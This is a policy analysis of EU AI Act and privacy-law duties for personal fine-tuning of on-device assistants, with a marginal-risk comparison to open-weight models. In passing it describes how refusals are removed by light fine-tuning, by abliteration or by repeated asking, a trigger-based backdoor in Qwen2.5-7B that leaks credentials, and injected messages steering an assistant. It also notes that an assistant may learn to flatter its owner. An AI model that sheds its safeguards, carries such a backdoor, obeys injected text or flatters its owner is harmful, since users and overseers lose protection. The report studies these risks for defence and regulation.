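The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to the effect on its safety, though. Guo and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with 100 harmless examples. Someone could argue that this is a significant change however little computation it took, since the one-third test is only indicative, but the argument is weaker for a small model that poses no systemic risk. A study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre considers measuring how a modified model's behaviour has changed, instead of relying on proxies such as computation, and explains why it is hard to say how much change makes a new model. A behavioural test would be harder still to apply to personal adapters, because whoever ran it would need access to the adapter.

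California's 2025 law on frontier models also counts computation and includes a developer's later fine-tuning in the total. But its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, more than 500 times what the example model used.

### Whose modification is it?

The one-third test applies only when someone other than the original provider changes the model. If the provider changes its own model, or has someone do so on its behalf, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the provider's duties continue.

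It isn't obvious which rule applies when a phone trains an adapter overnight. The user supplies the data and holds the finished weights. The developer wrote the training program, chose its settings and may be able to disable the adapter with a system update, as Apple did with app makers' adapters. The Commission decides such questions case by case, and a footnote to its guidelines names control over the weights as a possible factor. That factor favours treating the user as the modifier if the phone lets its owner copy, change and delete the adapter. If the phone doesn't allow this, the developer looks more like the modifier.

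The user is unlikely to become a provider in either case. A provider must place a model on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a person who keeps an adapter on their own phone does not supply it to anyone. The Act also places duties on deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems, but the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* excludes personal, non-professional use. A lawyer would therefore be a deployer if they trained an adapter on clients' files for work, but not if they trained one on family messages.

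If the user is the modifier, the personal adapter has no provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's commentary, says it isn't always clear whether the original provider, the modifier or both must comply when somebody fine-tunes a model.

### What the developer still has to do

The developer remains the provider of the base model, and its duties depend mainly on whether that model has systemic risk.

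| | Ordinary general-purpose model | Model with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep technical documentation, including test results | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model against attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks | No | Yes |
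| Track and report serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Protect the model against theft and cyberattack | No | Yes |

The example model falls in the middle column. These rules would require its developer to document any refusal tests it had run, but not to repeat them after users had trained adapters.

A phone model might still fall in the last column if a company made it by compressing a much larger one, though this is uncertain. The Commission uses a broad notion of "model" because techniques such as distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. But it also lets companies leave out the computation used to train the large model when they add up the small one's total.

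If the systemic-risk duties do apply, the developer probably has to consider personalisation. The Commission justifies its one-third threshold partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This suggests that it expects providers to foresee the effects of smaller ones, although it doesn't say so. The case for considering personalisation is strongest if the developer ships the training feature itself, since published experiments show that ordinary fine-tuning can stop a model refusing harmful requests. A feature that weakened refusals on millions of phones might be a systemic risk, although a single unsafe assistant would hardly be one.

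The duty also continues after release. The Commission expects ongoing measures, along with more thorough reviews at regular intervals and before important decisions. A voluntary code of practice turns the Act's duties into specific measures, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. Those that don't sign have to show compliance in another way and can expect more questions, including about how they have modified their models. Developers of ordinary models can also choose to adopt the code's systemic-risk commitments.

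Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, and require them to reduce a risk or recall a model. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A recall could reach phones through a system update, but an evaluation of the developer's model wouldn't include adapters that the developer doesn't have.

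The guidelines don't apply to liability law, so they don't settle who pays if an adapted model harms someone. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* examines liability for modified models alongside the AI Act. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) sets out two ways to regulate the risk. Lawmakers could make those who modify a model test it and report incidents, or make the original developer reduce the risks of modification. Only the second seems practical when the people modifying models are millions of private phone users.

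### Changes that a developer must foresee

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*). The most important change for personal models is a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to AI systems of any size, unlike the systemic-risk duties.

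The ban covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers other systems if they lack reasonable safeguards and such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification". If a phone lets users train an image generator on their own photos, someone could train it on photos of a colleague and ask for a nude picture. The text doesn't define a significant technical modification, but a company that offered personal training with one tap would have trouble arguing that using this feature counts as one. It would be safer to assume that the safeguards must still work after personal training.

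The recitals, which explain a law's purpose, list refusal training and content filters among the possible safeguards. They mention monitoring and reporting misuse only for providers that keep effective control, for example through a website, and only in line with privacy law. If someone bypasses a safeguard, the provider's duty to correct the problem depends on what is reasonable given how it distributed the system. A filter on the phone could satisfy much of this without reporting anything to the developer, whereas the EU's separate proposal on abuse material involves scanning and reporting.

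The European Union also changed the rules for people who turn an AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting an assistant to screen job applicants. Whoever makes the change becomes the new provider and takes over responsibility. The original provider has to help with documentation, known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out such a change. This could matter to an employer that personalises assistants for its staff. But the main high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 or, for some products, August 2028. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE.

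The code of practice remains voluntary. The 2025 guidelines still mention a power to extend it to every provider in the EU, but the Omnibus removed that power.

### Consent to look inside a phone

A developer's duties under the AI Act don't override privacy law. The amended Act states that it doesn't affect the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or the ePrivacy Directive, apart from narrow exceptions. One exception lets developers use sensitive personal data to detect bias, under strict conditions, but no similar exception covers testing a model's refusals.

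Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the law best known for cookie banners, allows a company to store information on a user's device, or access information already there, only if the user has agreed after a clear explanation (quoted in Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines to Clarify Scope of EU Cookie Notice and Consent*). The directive makes an exception for access strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested.

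The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, interprets this rule broadly in its *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2024). The National Law Review points out that "information" isn't limited to personal data. An adapter's weights would therefore count even if they revealed nothing about anyone. In EFDPO's *EDPB provides clarity on tracking techniques covered by the ePrivacy Directive*, the board's chair lists local processing among the techniques the guidelines discuss. *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule*, a commentary in Mondaq, warns that this broad reading may have unintended consequences.

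Making a report anonymous may not remove the need for consent. Even if a phone sends only a single encrypted number for a safety count, as it could with Google's private statistics, the developer still obtains information from the device. The assistant would work just as well without the count, which weakens any argument that the count is strictly necessary. A test that only blocks an unsafe adapter is easier to defend, because nothing reaches the developer and the test is part of a feature the user asked for.

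### Whose data is in an adapter

The GDPR applies only to personal data. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. According to *European Data Protection Board adopts opinion on AI Models*, a model is anonymous if it is unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into it or extract their data by asking it questions. The opinion doesn't bind companies, though regulators will probably follow it.

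A federated model trained on millions of phones with strong differential privacy has a good chance of passing. A personal adapter probably doesn't, since its purpose is to reproduce one person's habits, and anyone who takes it from a known user's phone already knows whose it is. A developer that collected adapters for testing would therefore probably be collecting personal data. The opinion doesn't settle every question about such testing, since it leaves out sensitive data, profiling and data protection by design, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*.

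The GDPR exempts people who process data for purely personal or household purposes, so someone can train an adapter on friends' messages without becoming legally responsible for data protection. The exemption doesn't cover a company that provides the means for this processing. A developer that decides why and how the phone processes the messages may have duties under the GDPR even though it never sees the messages, but it is debatable how far this applies to training that stays on the phone.

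Under data minimisation, a company may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. A developer that could learn enough from invented users or a local test would struggle to justify collecting real users' adapters. On this reading of the two privacy laws, the options compare as follows.

| Check | What the developer receives from phones | Consent under the ePrivacy rule | Personal data reaching the developer |
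| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test adapters made for invented users | Nothing | Not needed | None |
| Block unsafe adapters on the phone | Nothing | Arguably not needed | None |
| Count failures privately | A noisy total | Probably needed | Little or none |
| Report each user's result | "Pass" or "fail" | Probably needed | A little about each user |
| Collect the adapters | The weights | Needed | A great deal, perhaps about other people too |

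### Where the duties conflict

The AI Act and privacy law hardly conflict for an ordinary phone model, because the Act doesn't require the developer to check adapters. For a model with systemic risk, the developer can do much of the required work on its own servers, then add checks on users' devices and results that users agree to share.

The conflict is sharper after a serious incident. Suppose a model with systemic risk has been trained on a user's phone, then gives the user dangerous medical advice, and the user ends up in hospital. The developer has to track and report relevant information about serious incidents, and will want to know whether the adapter caused the error. If the user won't share the adapter, the developer can report what it knows and try to reproduce the fault with invented data, but the AI Act doesn't entitle it to take the adapter from the phone.

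Consent would only partly solve that problem. It has to be freely given, so it would more likely be valid if users could refuse to share their adapters and still use the assistant.

A user also can't consent for other people. An adapter trained on private messages may contain information about a friend's illness or a relative's debts, and the developer would need a separate legal basis to process it. Varytimidou's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* says the board accepts that AI developers can sometimes rely on a legitimate interest instead of consent. This requires weighing that interest against those of the people concerned, and the GDPR sets stricter conditions for health data. A test that runs on the phone and keeps its results there avoids most of these problems, but the developer then couldn't explain what happened to the user in hospital.

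## Fine-tuning open-weight models at home as the point of comparison

Developers publish the weights of many capable language models, and anyone who downloads one can privately train it on anything. A company's checks on phones and servers don't cover that copy. So if a phone feature trains personal adapters that the developer can't see, the risk it adds depends on what its users would have done without the feature.

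### Marginal risk

Researchers call this added risk "marginal risk". In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues defined it for open-weight models as how much these models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology, such as web search. They examined seven studies of possible misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six left out part of the analysis needed to show that open models added risk.

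In their account, open models differ from closed ones in five ways: they are widely available, they are easy to customise, they run on the user's own hardware, and the developer can neither withdraw them nor monitor their use. A phone model with a personal adapter also runs on the user's hardware without monitoring. But its developer can often withdraw it, as Apple did with app makers' adapters, and the phone's software can limit how far users customise it.

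In their two worked examples, they judged the marginal risk to be low for automated discovery of security flaws and considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Attackers already had tools for finding flaws, and defenders could use the open models too. Photoshop had long made the sexual images possible, but once somebody shared an open model fine-tuned for the purpose, people without any skill could produce them. The fact that people could already do something is therefore a weak argument that a new tool adds little risk if the tool makes it much easier.

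### The six steps applied to scam messages

Kapoor and colleagues divide the analysis into six steps. Suppose the worry is that someone will train a phone assistant to write messages that trick people into sending money.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is one person with a phone, little technical skill and an assistant that normally refuses to write scams.
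2. Establish the risk that exists anyway. People write scams by hand, and they can also use an open model.
3. List the existing defences. Email services and operating systems filter suspicious messages, banks can question unusual payments, and fraud is a crime. These defences work the same way whichever model wrote the message.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. If the phone's model writes no better than an open one, the added risk comes mainly from convenience, since the user doesn't have to install anything. An assistant that can read and send the owner's messages may add more.
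5. Ask how easily defences could adapt. The developer could add a separate filter to the phone or withdraw the feature in an update, neither of which it could force on someone running an open model.
6. State the assumptions. This analysis assumes that a comparable open model stays available and that a person with little skill can get it to work.

For scams, the marginal risk comes out small, and most of the uncertainty is in the last step. Other threats need their own analysis. An image generator that learned a colleague's face with one tap would look more like the case that Kapoor and colleagues considered serious.

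How much risk on-device training adds can also depend on what the user would have done without it. Training on 5,000 harmless examples raised the attack success rate against Guo and colleagues' Llama model by 38.6 percentage points. Doing that training on a phone adds none of this increase if the user would otherwise have trained the same model at home on the same data, but all of it if the user would otherwise have kept the original assistant.

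### Official use of the idea since 2024

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024) recommended monitoring powerful open models but not restricting them. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency based this on a marginal risk analysis, which covers the risks specific to open weights and excludes the general risks of AI.

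The NTIA acknowledged that the evidence was weak. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes its view that, even with perfect forecasts of what models will do, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* lists the agency's recommendations, which include measuring how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones. The agency did not rule out restrictions later.

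The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described broad agreement by January 2025 that openness should be judged by its marginal risk. The review added that companies or regulators must first decide how much risk is tolerable. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have since measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. Policy has changed less. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August 2026 that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing cyber risk covered certain closed models but apparently no open ones.

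### How far open models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Between January and late May 2026, the best open model was on average four months, or eight points, behind the best closed one. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April, scored 151.6, while GPT-5.5 Pro, a closed model from the same month, scored 159.4.

For the four-month figure, an open model counts as having caught up unless the closed model is clearly better. If the open model has to score higher, the average lag is six months. Epoch warns that the real gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on benchmarks with private questions and because companies don't release all their best closed models.

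*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured only cyber skills. It found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and a model almost seven months older on longer simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model and put its overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

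| Evaluator | What it measured | Lag of the best open model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Long simulated cyberattacks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, GLM-5.3 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

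Measuring a gap in months can also make it look small when models are improving quickly. In a joint British and American test reported by The Decoder, Kimi K3, then the strongest open model on cyber tasks, trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with the attacks.

Models this capable are usually too big for a phone. Qwen3-235B, an open model in Epoch's data, has 235 billion weights. At four bits each, they would take up about 118 gigabytes, while Geyko and colleagues' iPhone had 12 gigabytes of memory. Open models that do run on phones include SmolLM3-3B, which that team used, and Google's newer Gemma 4 E4B.

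Small models have improved quickly. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, a Llama model with seven billion weights scored about 15% in July 2023, and a Granite model with eight billion scored 93% in May 2026 (RedMonk, 2026). Tunguz, a technology investor, claims that Gemma 4 E4B matches GPT-4o, a leading closed model from 23 months earlier, but he bases this on a single coding test.

A person at home can use models too large for a phone. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best available performance within a year. Someone with a gaming computer may therefore be able to run a model considerably stronger than a personalised phone assistant.

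### What it takes to adapt one

*Running golf swing analysis on an Android device* (O'Reilly, 2026) describes adapting Gemma 4 E4B for a sports coaching app. O'Reilly wanted the small model to give the kind of golf swing advice the app had been getting from Gemini, Google's large hosted model. He had Gemini comment on a folder of video clips, then trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter to imitate the comments. The adapter had 4,538,368 weights, equal to 0.057% of the model's 7.9 billion.

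He trained it on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory. Training used about 40 gigabytes, much of it for images, because the model had to process four frames from each clip. He then merged the adapter into the model and converted the result to run on an Android phone.

This took programming skill and an expensive laptop, though changing only how a model answers text could take much less of both. Geyko and colleagues trained a text adapter in 4.1 gigabytes on a phone. The technical barrier is therefore low for a hobbyist but still high for most people who would use an assistant that came with their phone.

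### What each person could do anyway

A user determined to remove a model's refusals gains little from hidden personalisation if an equally capable open model exists. They can fine-tune the open model at home or remove its safety constraints through "abliteration", which CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes. Sometimes they need neither method. When the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. Making the phone's model tamper-resistant would change little for this user while unprotected alternatives remained available.

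Users would gain more if the company shipped a stronger model than any they could download. This is unlikely for a model that has to fit on a phone, but a company could let users train private adapters for its best hosted model inside an enclave. On current figures, those users would be four to seven months ahead of anyone using open models. The gap would persist because the company would keep replacing its model with a better one. The enclave would need to test every adapter, since users couldn't do the same thing at home with an open model.

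The unaware user would probably never have fine-tuned anything, so the existence of open models is irrelevant here. The right comparison is the assistant they had before the feature changed it. Kapoor and colleagues' definition covers only intentional misuse, so it leaves this case out.

Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model at least knows that they have changed it. Companies that fine-tune these models also get warnings about weakened protections, such as the one from Microsoft and NVIDIA described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), and can run their own tests. A phone's owner may not know that training has taken place on the device.

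An unaware user may rarely ask for anything a model should refuse, but they might ask about a dangerous dose of medicine while in distress, or lend their phone to a child. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) also argues that replies that each seem acceptable can still push a person in a harmful direction through repetition and feedback. An assistant that keeps training on its owner's reactions creates that kind of feedback, so it may learn to flatter more if its owner responds well to flattery.

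Private fine-tuning is a poor comparison for a malicious client in federated learning because it changes only the attacker's own copy, not a model that others share. The closest equivalent with open models is publishing a sabotaged one. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented GPU. When someone ran the model as a coding assistant, a trigger made it leak the project's credentials.

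A sabotaged download harms only people who choose to install it, and they can protect themselves by checking that the original developer signed the file. A signature wouldn't help users of a sabotaged federated model, because the developer itself would have distributed the model with a genuine signature.

### Scale, default settings and access

Personal training on phones can produce more unsafe models than home fine-tuning, even if each adapter is much less likely to fail. If 100,000 people fine-tuned open models at home and 10% of the models lost their refusals, there would be 10,000 unsafe models. If a phone maker turned on personal training for 100 million people and only 0.1% of the adapters failed, there would be 100,000 unsafe models.

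The default setting could reverse that result. If the feature were off by default and 5% of owners turned it on, the same failure rate would produce 5,000 unsafe adapters. Those owners would also have chosen to use the feature, and the phone could display an explanation of the risk when they turned it on.

Failures on phones are also more likely to happen together. Hobbyists use different models and training settings, so one person's mistake rarely affects the rest. Phones from one manufacturer would share a base model and a training program, so a bad update could damage adapters on all of them in the same week. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point about applications that depend on one model. However, the phone maker can repair a shared fault with one update, which nobody can do for every hobbyist's model.

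An assistant that comes with the phone may also be able to read messages, open accounts and send replies. A model running alone on a laptop can only produce text unless its owner connects it to something like an email account and decides what to allow. ProjectDiscovery's backdoor did damage because the coding tool gave the model access to something worth stealing. If a phone assistant learned to follow instructions it should refuse, a stranger's message might be enough to make it forward private information, even though its owner had never asked for anything harmful.

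### When the baseline is too high

Reasoning from marginal risk can make an unacceptable situation seem normal. If open models already give criminals too much help, showing that a phone assistant gives no more doesn't make either safe. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects in particular to judging each open release against earlier ones, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and warns that this practice could let risk grow exponentially.

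If each release is 5% riskier than the one before, each increase looks minor, but the risk more than doubles after 15 releases. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that if a company's baseline includes what it expects competitors to do, each company may act recklessly because it thinks the others will. It is also unclear whether a company should include its own models in its baseline. Google, for example, publishes the Gemma models and makes phone software. If it offered personal adapters for a similar built-in model, it could cite Gemma to argue that the adapters added no risk, even though Google had created that baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that organisations have no common baseline, which leaves each free to choose a convenient one.

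Supporters of the marginal-risk approach can reply that blocking a feature that adds no risk doesn't lower the baseline and only removes the feature's benefits, which here include keeping private messages on the phone. If open models are too dangerous, governments need to address those models directly or strengthen society's defences. In a July letter described by CBS News, more than 70 companies argued that open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used some to investigate an attack on its servers after closed models refused to help.

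That reply applies to the determined user, who already has the alternative. It doesn't address gradual growth, which calls for a limit on total risk. A regulator could fix the baseline at a particular year and set a maximum increase from there. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that the increase should be an absolute number, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

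A developer can withdraw a phone feature more easily than an open release, so a mistaken judgment about the feature needn't be permanent. But the developer has to notice the harm first. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends testing again after any material change to a model's training data or methods. Personal training changes the data on every phone, so the developer can't rely on a comparison it made at launch.

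### Evidence of a positive marginal risk

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes expressing companies' limits on cyber risk as additional expected harm per year, though its own figures are only illustrative. A simple version for personal adapters would be

added harm = N · (q₁ − q₀) · h

where N is the number of users, q₁ the yearly chance of a harmful incident per user with the feature, q₀ the chance without it, and h the average harm per incident. For people who would otherwise use an open model, q₀ includes the harm they would do with that model. If N is one million and the feature raises the chance from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000, it adds 20 incidents a year.

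Researchers could assess the risk from determined users with an uplift study, which measures how much a tool helps people do something harmful. One group would use the personalised phone assistant and another the best open model its members could run, and both would attempt safe stand-ins for harmful tasks. If the phone group completed more tasks or finished sooner, the marginal risk would be positive. The study should include people who have never fine-tuned a model, because convenience might matter more than ability.

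To study the effect on unaware users, the developer could turn on personal training for a random half of volunteers and have every phone run the same refusal test. If 0.1% of assistants fail without personal training and 0.2% fail with it, the study would need about 23,500 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. More failures in the half with personal training would establish a loss of protection, but the developer would still need incident reports to learn how often that loss led to harm.

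The most useful evidence about malicious clients would be a backdoor that survived in a federated language model under realistic conditions, where attackers were a small share of the clients and the defences were ones a company would use. Researchers would then compare how many people the backdoor reached with how many install sabotaged open models.

The effect of account access needs a separate experiment. Researchers could connect the adapted model and the original model each to a fake inbox, send both the same malicious messages, and count how often each leaked information or took an action its owner hadn't requested. If the adapted model did worse, personal training would have added a risk that comparing the two models' written answers could miss.
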